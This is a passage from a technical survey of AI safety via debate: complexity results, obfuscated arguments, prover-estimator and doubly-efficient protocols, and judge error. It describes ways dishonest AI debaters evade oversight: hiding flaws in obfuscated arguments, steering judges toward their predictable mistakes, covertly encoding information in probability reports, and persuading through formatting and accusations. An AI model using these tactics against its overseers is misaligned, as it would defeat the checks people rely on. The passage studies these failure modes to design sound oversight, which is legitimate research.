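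The first step is to reduce the number of speeches the judge reads. In a formula game where every speech repeats all the earlier moves, the judge could read just the last two speeches, but a debater might misquote the opponent or change an earlier move. So each speech must contain a tree of the debater's answers to all the opponent's challenges so far, and the debate continues for many more rounds than there are variables. If the last two speeches agree on a complete line of play, the judge evaluates the formula on it. If they don't, one of the debaters has been stalling, so the judge picks two consecutive earlier speeches at random and checks them for a changed answer or an unanswered challenge.

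When the formula is false and Bob plays well, at most n − 1 of these pairs fail to expose Alice. With 100 variables and 2,003 speeches, the judge chooses from 1,000 pairs, so Alice escapes at most 9.9% of the time.

The judge now reads only four speeches, but each may be very long. To reduce this to a constant number of bits, Condon and colleagues use the PCP theorem. It shows how to rewrite a proof of any NP claim so that a judge who reads a few randomly chosen bits has a good chance of noticing if the claim is false. The debaters write their speeches in an error-correcting code, so that changing one bit of a speech changes a large share of the encoded bits. At the end, Alice adds a proof, rewritten as the PCP theorem describes, that the judge would have ruled in her favour. Since Bob might garble his own encoding, she also encodes his speeches and proves that her copies are accurate.

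A constant number of bits is consistent with the minimum of about log n because the two results count different things. Condon and colleagues count only the bits the judge reads from the debate, not those it reads from the question. Their judge can therefore find out whether a string has an odd number of 1s by counting them, without reading any of the debate. Under the 2026 measure, this would take n lookups.

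The coins, like Bob's pointer, determine where the judge reads. Choosing a place in a transcript of polynomial length takes a number of bits proportional to log n, which must come from Bob or the coins. Without coins, a judge who reads a constant number of debate bits, or even log n of them, at places fixed in advance can decide only problems in P, because a program can try every way of filling those places, and log n places can be filled in only n ways. Cross-examination reaches PSPACE without coins because Bob's pointer determines where the judge reads next.

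Coin tosses also help judges with very little memory. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (Demirci and Say, 2012) proves that a polynomial-time judge with logarithmic memory can decide all of PSPACE if it can toss coins, but only P if it can't. A judge with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses can decide exactly the problems in P. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) shows that this judge's probability of error can be as small as desired, even if failing to reach a verdict counts as an error.

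### What the judge's saving costs

Alice has to write one extra bit for every gate, which for the 100-cell machine could add about 262,000 bits to a 36,630-bit debate. Limiting the judge to a constant number of bits can lengthen the debate even more. Drucker estimates in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* that the approach of Condon and colleagues increases the length at least cubically, and gives a construction that keeps the length nearly proportional to the size of the judge's circuit.

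The debaters must also know every gate in the circuit that describes the judge's procedure, and nobody can write down such a circuit for a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a person, or a language model whose workings the debaters can't exploit. They suggest that the human effort needed for supervision grows only with log n, but their measure leaves out the work of designing the circuit, which is where human judgement is needed, rather than in checking a single gate.

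Bob has to find the wrong gate. If Alice gives one wrong value among a million, a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of naming it. Bob can find it reliably by evaluating the circuit himself, which is the work the judge avoids. This takes him only polynomial time, but playing the preceding debate well may take much longer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address that problem in their work on debaters with limited computing power.

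Cross-examination also makes the judge depend more on Bob. A judge who reads the whole transcript and evaluates the circuit knows at least that the winning moves pass the test H. With cross-examination, Alice can win with moves that fail the test if Bob misses the error or lets it pass on purpose.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) has the judge question a single untrusted AI system, to avoid relying on an honest second one. The judge restores the system to a saved state before asking each new question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. In an experiment with the digit classifier from the 2018 debate paper, the judge consulted the classifier about 76 times to check computations that used it up to 67 million times. But the method works only if changing a small fraction of the classifier's answers would leave the final result the same.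 Cross-examination doesn't need this condition, because an honest Bob can point to a single wrong answer.

The debaters also have some freedom in what they write, even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a version of cross-examination in which Alice reports probabilities and Bob objects if one is too far off. Alice can shift each report slightly without risking defeat, and use the shifts to convey information about something other than the question. The amount she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

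### A judge who can follow three statements at a time

Irving and colleagues had considered a different limit in 2018. They imagined a judge who reads a whole debate of 100 statements but can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. They noted that such debates can decide all of PSPACE, provided each statement has polynomial length.

In the bisection debate, for example, the judge can check Bob's new pair using only the two statements just before it, the previous pair and Alice's midpoint. Beyond that, the judge only has to remember whether anyone has broken a rule.

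Irving and colleagues were less sure that people could judge through a window this way. They thought it would feel less natural to people and might lead to more mistakes. Their example is a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says a particular lemma contains the first mistake, and the debate narrows to a few statements about "functors". She accepts that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what these terms mean can still see that she has contradicted herself. But the judge might also accept a step that only looks logical if the other debater fails to point out its flaw.

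## How much computing power do optimal debaters need?

The outcome depends more on the debaters when the judge reads less. Theorem 1 assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It probably needs an assumption this strong, because anyone who can play these debates perfectly can also answer the questions being debated.

### Playing both sides

Suppose a program can find an optimal move in any position of the formula game. To find out whether a formula with 100 variables is true, we can use the program to choose Alice's first move, then Bob's reply, and so on. After 100 calls every variable has a value, and we evaluate the formula. Both sides have played optimally, so the formula is true exactly when Alice has won.

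The same method works for every debate in Theorem 1. A debate with k moves takes k calls to the program and one run of the judge H. If each call took polynomial time, the whole procedure would too, and P would equal PSPACE. Optimal debating is therefore at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. It is also no harder than the hardest problems in PSPACE, because the depth-first search that determines who wins can also find a winning move using only polynomial memory.

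If optimal debaters ran in polynomial time, the judge could run one itself and would not need the debate. So if PSPACE is larger than P, some of the debates in Theorem 1 need debaters that can compute things no polynomial-time program can.

### The price of searching the tree

The obvious way to play perfectly is to search the whole game tree, which has 2ⁿ leaves for a formula with n variables. At a billion leaves per second, the search takes about a second for 30 variables, 37 years for 60, and 40 trillion years for 100.

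A search can skip some of the tree, because once it finds a winning move in a position it can ignore the other move. If it always tried the right move first, it would visit only 2⁵⁰ leaves for a formula with 100 strictly alternating variables, which would take about 13 days. But nothing guarantees that it will try the right move first, and with 200 variables it would have to visit 2¹⁰⁰ leaves even if it always did.

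Santhanam and Williams proved in 2015 that some of this saving does not depend on luck. Their randomized algorithm takes time around 2 to the power n − cq, where c is some constant above zero and q is the number of blocks, meaning runs of neighbouring variables with the same quantifier. If the quantifier changes at every variable, the exponent falls by a fixed fraction of n, but the time is still exponential. Practical solvers play out branches and record new clauses that rule out similar branches later. They also take exponential time in the worst case, according to AIhub.

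### If small circuits could play perfectly

Training a debater might take exponential time but produce a network of modest size that plays perfectly in a fraction of a second. In circuit terms, for each length n there might be a polynomial-size circuit that correctly decides every quantified formula of up to n symbols, even if nobody has a practical way to find it. Alice could use such a circuit to choose her moves by trying both values of her variable and keeping one for which the circuit outputs "true".

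If such circuits existed, long debates would be pointless, because two moves would do:

1. Alice writes down a circuit C, which she says decides every formula of up to n symbols.
2. Bob names one formula G where, he says, C contradicts itself.

The judge first runs C on the formula in question, and Alice loses if the output is 0. Then the judge checks C at G. If G begins with a quantifier, the judge runs C on G and on the two formulas obtained by setting G's first variable to 0 and to 1. The output for G must be the larger of the other two outputs if the quantifier is ∃, and the smaller if it is ∀. If G has no variables left, the judge evaluates G and compares the result with C's output. Alice wins if C passes this check.

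A circuit that passes this check at every formula is right about every formula. It is right about formulas with no variables, since the judge can evaluate those directly. The truth of a formula with one variable follows from the truth of two formulas with none, so the circuit is also right about formulas with one variable, then two, and so on up to n. So if the formula in question is false, any circuit that outputs 1 for it must fail the check at some formula, which Bob can point out. If the formula is true, Alice provides a correct circuit, which passes the check at every formula Bob could choose.

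Take the false formula from the formula game:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ [(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or not x₃)]

Suppose Alice's circuit outputs 1 for the formula, for the formula with x₁ = 1, and for the formula with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The last of these simplifies to ∃x₃ [x₃ and not x₃]. If the circuit outputs 0 for both values of x₃, Bob names this last formula, because the circuit output 1 for it and the larger of 0 and 0 is 0. If the circuit outputs 1 for either value, Bob names the formula with that value filled in, and the judge evaluates it and gets 0.

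Bob can find the contradiction quickly if he has a correct circuit of his own. He starts at the formula in question, where the two circuits disagree. As long as Alice's circuit passes the check, the circuits must also disagree about at least one of the two shorter formulas, so he moves to one where they disagree. He finds a failed check after at most one move per variable.

The condition for Alice to win has the form "there exists a C such that for all G", which is the form of Σ₂P. TQBF would therefore be in Σ₂P, and so would everything else in PSPACE. The polynomial hierarchy lies inside PSPACE, so it would collapse to its second level. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published the first argument of this kind, about circuits for satisfiability, in 1980. Most complexity theorists doubt that the hierarchy collapses, though nobody has ruled it out. If it doesn't collapse, training cannot produce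 polynomial-size networks that play every formula game perfectly.

The argument concerns the worst case, so a network might still play perfectly on the questions people ask. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think an AI system's advantage is likely to lie in such questions. They doubt that any machine will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. They suggest that a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an NP-hard problem because it has learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

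Debaters may be unable to learn a winning strategy even when one exists. Lechner and colleagues model debaters who know a set of rules that includes the judge's rule, but not which one the judge uses. After each debate, the debaters learn the verdict but not the right answer. In some of these problems, debaters who try to beat each other can't learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate to explore the judge's rule can do so after only a constant number of mistakes.

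### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, researchers could use the exponential time hypothesis to argue that perfect play takes exponential time, as AIhub's account of solvers did in 2022. The hypothesis is now known to be false, so these arguments no longer hold, but Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that their conclusions may still be true.

OpenAI's algorithm works for k-SAT, where clauses have at most k literals, for any fixed k, not only for 3-SAT. It also counts the satisfying assignments. The exponent in its running time is a constant times n log log n / √log n. The result also refutes the strong exponential time hypothesis, that the time needed for k-SAT gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as k grows. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, using an algorithm that also counts satisfying assignments. An internal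 Claude model found the core of that algorithm on 16 October without human input, writing 14 million tokens (word fragments) in the process.

The improvement over 2ⁿ grows extremely slowly. Ignoring the constant, the factor log log n / √log n equals 1 when n is 65,536 and falls to one half only at n = 2²⁵⁶, about 10⁷⁷. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it saves nothing on any formula that fits in a computer.

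All of this concerns formulas in which every quantifier is ∃. If a formula also contains ∀ but ends in a block of ∃ variables, a program can try every setting of the earlier variables and use the new k-SAT algorithm on what remains. With 1,000 earlier variables and a million in the last block, that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs of the algorithm, while the full tree has 2 to the power 1,001,000 leaves. But when the quantifiers alternate strictly, the last block is a single variable and the gain disappears.

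Counting satisfying assignments doesn't avoid this difficulty. Of the two example formulas from the formula game, the true one has three and the false one has four.

There seems to be no comparable breakthrough for alternating formulas. Santhanam and Williams also have a randomized algorithm for polynomial-size formulas with n variables in q blocks, which runs in time around 2^(n − n^(1/(q+1))). With 10,000 variables in three blocks, it cuts the running time from about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to about 2⁹⁹⁹⁰, a factor of roughly a thousand. The small-circuit argument does not use the exponential time hypothesis, so it still holds.

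### Flaws that neither debater can find

Nobody expected to train debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano recall the hope that AI systems would have compact ways of thinking about problems whose human-readable arguments are exponentially long, and could then unpack only the disputed parts of an argument. They gave up much of this hope because, in their 2020 experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument whose flaw neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

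Bisection requires Bob to know which half of Alice's claim is false, but he may know only that the whole claim is false. Suppose Alice claims that 2,021 is prime. Bob computes that 2²⁰²⁰ leaves a remainder of 661 when divided by 2,021. For any odd prime p, 2 to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p, so 2,021 can't be prime. A composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root, which for 2,021 is just under 45, so Alice splits her claim into two: 2,021 has no factor from 2 to 22, and it has none from 23 to 44. Bob can't tell from his remainder which of these is false.

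One of these claims must be false, but Bob's calculation doesn't show which. The number is small enough that he can try every candidate and find 43. Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody knew. A similar test quickly shows that it is composite, but picking the right half at every turn would amount to factoring it. Bob has to guess, and the debate almost certainly ends at a number that doesn't divide RSA-2048, so Alice wins.

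In logic, Alice can do the same for any false claim F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and defends F with two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Alice can then split each claim again with a fresh statement. For example, she can support A with "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A', then A". Both are true if A is true, and exactly one is true if A is false. After 20 rounds of splitting, she has 1,048,576 claims, only one of which is false, and Bob can say only that each has about a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

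The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same. Suppose Alice gives a correct argument with a million necessary steps, and a dishonest Bob says it contains a flaw he can't find. Any step the judge checks will be correct, but that would almost always happen in a flawed argument this long too. Barnes and Christiano concede that the RSA example is easy to spot, since Bob might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than checking a proof of the primality test. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no way to tell these from honest ones. The honest arguments were unwieldy too. Their sample trees already contained about 30 claims with less than half of each tree filled in. At the bottom of a tree, the debaters might disagree only about whether a claim was certain or 96% likely, and the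 judge often needed at least 99% confidence to side with the honest debater.

Expertise doesn't necessarily help a debater find the flaw in an argument. A physicist may know the answer from long experience with similar problems, while the argument that a layperson can follow has a completely different structure. The physicist can then be sure that its conclusion is wrong but not know which step is wrong.

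Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with debaters limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This class resembles NP, except that the judge may toss coins while checking the witness and has to be right only with high probability. To prove this limit, suppose that honest Alice, once she has a witness, and honest Bob both run in polynomial time. Alice can give the witness to the judge, who then runs both debaters' programs to see who wins. If the claim is true, Alice wins, because honest Alice beats every opponent. If it is false, Bob wins, because honest Bob beats anything Alice's program can do, whatever witness it starts from. The judge therefore needs only the witness, so the claim can be decided in MA. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves a related result, that a debate with an efficient honest opponent can be replaced by a protocol in which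 a single debater convinces the judge, with the same guarantees.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Even if efficient debaters can't extend what a polynomial-time judge can decide, they can save the judge work. A judge who runs both debaters' programs may have to consult people about thousands of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate to reduce this work, proposing it in 2023 and publishing it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. The honest debater must be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge must do far less work than either debater.

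In this model, human judgement is a black box. The computation under debate can query it, but nobody can inspect how it reaches its answers. The debaters can predict those answers from what they have learned about people, while each of the judge's questions takes up a real person's time. Interactive proofs, in which the judge questions a single powerful debater, are of little help here because the theorem that they can decide all of PSPACE fails in general for computations that consult a black box.

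The table gives the resources needed, up to constant factors, for a computation of T steps that uses S cells of memory and sends people questions of length ℓ. K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers.

| Debate | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | T log T | S log T | a constant number |
| Cross-examination | T log T | ℓ log T | a constant number |
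| Cross-examination with random steps | K² T log T | K² + ℓ log T | K² |

In the bisection debate, Alice runs the T-step computation once, keeps a record and reads the midpoints off it, so she doesn't have to search the game tree. Bob runs the disputed part to find which half is wrong. Since this part halves every round, his total work is also proportional to T, apart from a logarithmic factor. The debaters' work is therefore polynomial if T is. The theorem also holds for a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but the debaters then have to run about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

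In cross-examination, obfuscation fails because Alice has to write out the whole computation. Bob can go through her steps one at a time and stop at the first wrong one.

Both methods also work when Alice has to come up with a solution herself, such as a plan or a contract. She states the solution, and the debate is about the procedure for checking it. For a long contract, a person might have to judge only a few sentences. The table covers the work of checking the solution but not of finding it.

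The drawback is that Alice has to write out every step in a form that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give up the exponentially long arguments that made Theorem 1 interesting, and even a polynomial-length argument can be too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-readable version can be infeasibly long even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. Debaters would then have to go back to exploring one path through an argument nobody has written out, and the obfuscation problem would return.

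### Tossing coins together

The last row of the table answers a question left open in 2018, how to debate a computation with random steps without letting Alice choose the noise. It also allows for the fact that people disagree, so that a question to the black box has only some probability of getting a yes. At each step of the computation, the debaters do the following:

1. Alice states the probability p that the next bit is 1.
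2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, with neither able to see the other's in advance.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. If the result is at most p, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob may stop the debate and object to p. The judge then samples that step many times and rules for Bob if p is too far from the observed frequency.

If Bob never objects, the final bit decides the debate. Suppose p is 0.5, Alice supplies 0.7 and Bob supplies 0.6. The sum is 1.3, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.3, which is below p, so the bit is 1. As long as one debater's number is random, the result is too, whatever the other debater does. If Bob chooses his numbers at random, about 500 of 1,000 such bits will be 1, even if Alice wants them all to be.

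Brown-Cohen and colleagues give as one example a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates that three quarters of people would agree that the flaw is there. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of people and compares Alice's estimate with the share who agree about the flaw.

Small errors in p can add up over many steps, and K limits their effect on the answer. If every probability in the computation shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. Suppose a plan succeeds only if people approve all of its 1,000 steps, and they approve each step independently with probability 99.9%. The plan then succeeds 37% of the time. Raising the probability for each step to 100% makes the plan always succeed, so a shift of 0.1 percentage points per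 step moves the result by 63 points, and K is at least 630. The number of questions the judge asks grows with K², so the method takes fewer questions than asking about every step only if K is well below √T.

The constants are also large. The number of samples the judge takes doesn't grow with T, but even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million after an objection, and the honest side is then guaranteed only a 3/5 chance of winning. Repeating the debate raises the odds of a correct verdict, and a more careful analysis could surely lower the number of samples.

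### Betting on subclaims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first posted in June 2025, goes back to exploring a single path but gives Bob an easier job. He only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw, and Alice has to find a mistake in his probabilities.

Alice begins by answering the question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small opening reward that depends on how well her answer agrees with his estimate. Each round then runs as follows:

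1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims, with an agreed rule for working out the claim's truth from theirs.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. These numbers imply a new probability for the current claim.
4. If the new probability differs from his old one in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If she named the wrong direction, she loses points.
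5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it carries over.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the debaters score Bob's probability against that verdict. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This implies a probability of zero for the main claim, so Alice gets no opening reward for asserting it. She then has to pick a subclaim. If she says that 90% is too low and a person checks the subclaim at once, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten. On average she gains nothing, so she no longer benefits from hiding a flaw so well that she can't find it herself.

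Bob's probabilities don't have to be correct, only good enough that Alice can't find a pattern in their errors. To prove that this is affordable, the researchers start Bob with equal probabilities for all combinations. Whenever some strategy available to Alice detects a systematic error, they shift his probabilities to remove it. After a limited number of corrections, no strategy of hers can gain more than a small amount η on average. Over d rounds, on questions of length n, Bob needs a circuit with at most about

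q × 2³�q × n × d² / η²

gates, each of which may consult Alice's own program. With ten subclaims per round, the factor 2 to the power 3q is already about a billion, so q has to stay small. Nobody can carry out this construction, either, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good and fairly small Bob exists, and training would have to find him some other way.

Bob must produce such estimates in every round, so a whole debate takes about q × 2^(3q) × n × d³ / η² calls to Alice's program.

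### Arguments that survive small errors

Honest Alice has a harder time under these rules. Suppose her claim is true and depends on ten subclaims, all true. A dishonest Bob can again say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. His probability for each subclaim is off by only ten percentage points, but together his answers imply that the main claim has zero probability of being true.

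The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim changes its truth value with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. An argument that most studies support a drug has ρ = 4 if two thirds of them do.

With ρ = 4, if Bob is off by 80 points on the main claim, he must be off by at least 20 points on some subclaim, unless he contradicts himself. Alice knows the true answers, so she can pick that subclaim. Bob's error may shrink by a factor of four in each round, but the stakes grow by the same factor. When a person finally exposes his error, or he reveals it by switching to the truth, Alice gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

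An honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). An Alice who answers correctly only half the time can expect at most half of that, plus η. The trainers can therefore tell from her average score whether the training has worked.

A true claim loses if Alice's only arguments for it are unstable, such as a long mathematical proof that one wrong step invalidates. The paper presents this as a tradeoff for safety, because false claims lose on average even when their arguments are unstable, and suggests leaving mathematical subclaims to proof-checking software. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that training converges to a strategy for Alice that is best when Bob can adapt to it. This is a weaker kind of equilibrium than one where honesty is best whatever the opponent does.

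The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong. That preprint defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given the others, while the July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's probability on its own. Three of the paper's authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error.

### Choosing a subclaim by chance

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. In this protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive. If the argument isn't too sensitive, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, so he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

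If Alice's claim is false, her opponent picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ after d rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this probability is at least 1/64, and he has at least a 99% chance of catching her at least once in 300 debates. If each claim rests on 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgements. The guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

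Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. If the best argument for a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any reliable method needs people to answer on the order of ρᵈ questions.

In bisection, a computation is correct only if both halves are, so ρ = 2, and a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps has 100 levels. Bob's chance of reaching the error is then one in 2¹⁰⁰, no better than if he tossed a coin in every round. The bisection debate in Theorem 1 avoids this problem only because its Bob can work out which half is false.

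Li and colleagues see two possible ways past the limit. A cleverer protocol might use Bob against Alice, since he can solve the same problems she can. Or researchers could assume more about human judgement than its ability to answer questions. They describe *How to avoid debate*, a 2026 paper by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, which does without Bob. It requires either that a few wrong answers from the black box can't change the result, or that the black box has a simple algebraic form, which seems a strong assumption about human judgement.

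Limiting the debaters' computing power may also affect how much the judge needs to read. The result that reading about log n bits is enough assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether it holds without that assumption.

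## What happens when the judge or the debaters make mistakes?

Theorem 1 assumes that the debaters are perfect and that the judge is right at every leaf that play can reach. Irving and colleagues listed the assumption about the judge among the gaps in their model, which treats judges as "limited but free of error". Real judges make mistakes, and a debater who can predict a mistake can lead the debate to it.

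### One misjudged leaf

Return to the false formula from the formula game:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ [(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or not x₃)]

Bob wins by playing x₂ = 0, because some clause then fails whatever Alice does. If the judge always overlooks the "not" in the last clause, the verdict changes at only one of the eight leaves, (1, 0, 1), where the judge now accepts the formula.

Misjudging that one leaf is enough to reverse the result. Alice opens with x₁ = 1. If Bob plays x₂ = 0, she plays x₃ = 1 and the judge wrongly finds for her. If he plays x₂ = 1, she wins fairly. So Alice can win every debate about this false formula, even though the judge is right at seven of the eight leaves. Debaters who chose their moves at random would reach the misjudged leaf in only one debate out of eight, on average.

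Some mistakes do no harm. If the judge misread a leaf with x₂ = 1, Bob would still win by playing x₂ = 0. Mistakes matter at the leaves a winning strategy can lead to, and a long debate has many of them. In the debate with 20 alternating yes-or-no moves, Alice's winning strategy leads to 1,024 leaves. If she has no other winning strategy, a mistake against her at any of these leaves lets Bob win by steering there, unless another mistake helps her. With 100 alternating variables there are 2⁵⁰ such leaves, so even one mistake in a million billion verdicts could change who wins.

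### Random errors in a game tree

Computer chess researchers faced a similar problem around 1980. A chess program searches a few moves ahead, estimates who is winning in each position it reaches, and works backwards as if the estimates were correct. We can use the same calculation to find who wins a debate before a fallible judge, if the debaters know how the judge would rule at every leaf.

Judea Pearl worked out how errors spread through such a tree when they fall on the leaves independently. Lim and Lee (2006), in *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search*, give the equations for trees with two moves at each position. Let p be the probability that the player to move can force a win, α the probability that a lost position looks won, and β the probability that a won position looks lost. One level further from the leaves, the new values are

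α′ = 1 − (1 − β)²

β′ = α × [(1 − p)α + 2p(1 − β)] / (1 + p)

p′ = 1 − p².

A position is lost if the opponent can win after either move. It wrongly looks won if at least one of the two resulting positions looks lost for the opponent, which gives the first equation. When p is about 0.618, it stays the same at every level, so neither side dominates as the tree grows. The table shows how error rates of 1% and 10% at the leaves grow in such a tree.

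| Distance from the leaves | α, from 1% | β, from 1% | α, from 10% | β, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Two levels | 1.5% | 1.5% | 13.7% | 14.3% |
| Four levels | 2.3% | 2.3% | 18.0% | 20.1% |

Small errors grow by about half every two levels of the game tree. Luštrek (2004) notes in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* that in evenly matched games the overall error tends to 50%, the same as a coin toss.

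The chance of a wrong result shrinks instead if one side is far ahead. Suppose Alice truly wins at all four leaves of a two-move debate, and the judge gets each leaf wrong with probability 10%. Bob moves last, so Alice loses only if both of her opening moves let him reach a misjudged leaf. The chance is 0.19², or 3.6%, and in a four-move debate it falls to 0.5%.

All these figures assume that the debaters can foresee the errors. If a judge errs unpredictably 10% of the time, neither debater can steer towards the mistakes, and the verdict is wrong 10% of the time however long the debate is. Repeating the judgement and taking a majority then removes most of the error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) makes the same distinction between noise, which a procedure can overcome by sampling enough human answers, and systematic error.

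Training rewards whatever wins, so debaters can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes without being given a list of them. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues similarly expect that when AI systems carry out safety research, optimisation will concentrate the systems' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Why chess programs escape

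Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that, for infinitely many game trees, searching deeper makes a program's choices more random, as long as the search stops before the end of the game. As the errors build up, the available moves look increasingly equal in value. Chess programs, however, play better when they search deeper.

In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Nau (1983) compared two games with the same moves. The players take turns cutting a board into strips and keeping one strip, until a single square decides the winner. In one game, the squares have independent random values. In the other, squares reached by similar moves tend to have similar values. With five choices per turn and seven turns left, increasing the search depth from one move to five lowered the share of correct choices from 59.4% to 53.8% in the independent game and raised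 it from 96.9% to 99.8% in the other.

Chess is closer to the second game. Luštrek examined 450,000 positions from a chess program's search and found that the program's estimate usually changed little after one move. Pearl favoured another explanation, that chess contains many sudden endings, which a program evaluates correctly. He also calculated that without such endings, a wide class of evaluation methods must cut their error by more than half with each extra level of search to avoid the problem.

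This suggests that an extra move helps a debate only if it leaves the judge with a much easier question. Bisection is designed to do this by narrowing the dispute to a single step. Formula games otherwise resemble the independent board, because changing one bit can make a true formula false. Ordinary arguments may be more like chess positions. But a judge who is wrong about one argument will probably be wrong about similar ones, so Bob may not escape the error by rewording his.

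### The handwritten-digit experiment

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran an early test of debate with a fallible judge, in which two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge was a neural network they had trained on randomly chosen pixels from MNIST, a standard collection of such digits. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four.

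The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel's value, but the liar could choose misleading pixels. A search program chose the debaters' moves, without any training. Before each move, it ran 10,000 trial continuations, called rollouts, looked up the judge's verdict at the end of each, and concentrated on the moves that had done well so far. The liar could therefore search directly for the judge's mistakes.

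| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar can change digit | Honest wins, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A liar who hasn't committed to a digit can steer the judge towards 8, then switch to 3 if the honest debater's pixels rule out 8. Commitment makes the liar defend the same digit against every reply, and the judge only compares the scores of the two digits in dispute. The researchers still favoured the liar by playing nine games for each image, one per wrong digit, and counting a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded.

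The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% overstates what the arguing contributed. The commitment narrows the judge's choice from ten digits to two, which raises the accuracy of random guessing from 10% to 50%. Debates without a commitment are a fairer measure because the judge chooses among all ten digits. They still favour honesty, with a gain of 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four.

Speaking last helped both sides. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when the liar went first but only 51.0% when the liar went second. With a commitment, the figures were 86.7% and 83.8%.

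Most of the successful lies involved 8 and 9. A dishonest debater could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. "AI safety via debate" attributes these errors by the judge to its rule that debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, which prevented an honest debater from pointing to a gap where an 8 would have ink.

### Language models as judges

In one of their 2026 experiments on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge to see if it would depend more on the debate. Accuracy was lowest when Alice only gave a solution, higher when Bob criticised it, and highest when Alice could also reply. With the reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was with only the critique. More turns from the stronger model therefore made the judge more accurate on average. But Bob swayed the weakened judge easily, and Alice responded with mathematics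 but also with bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob.

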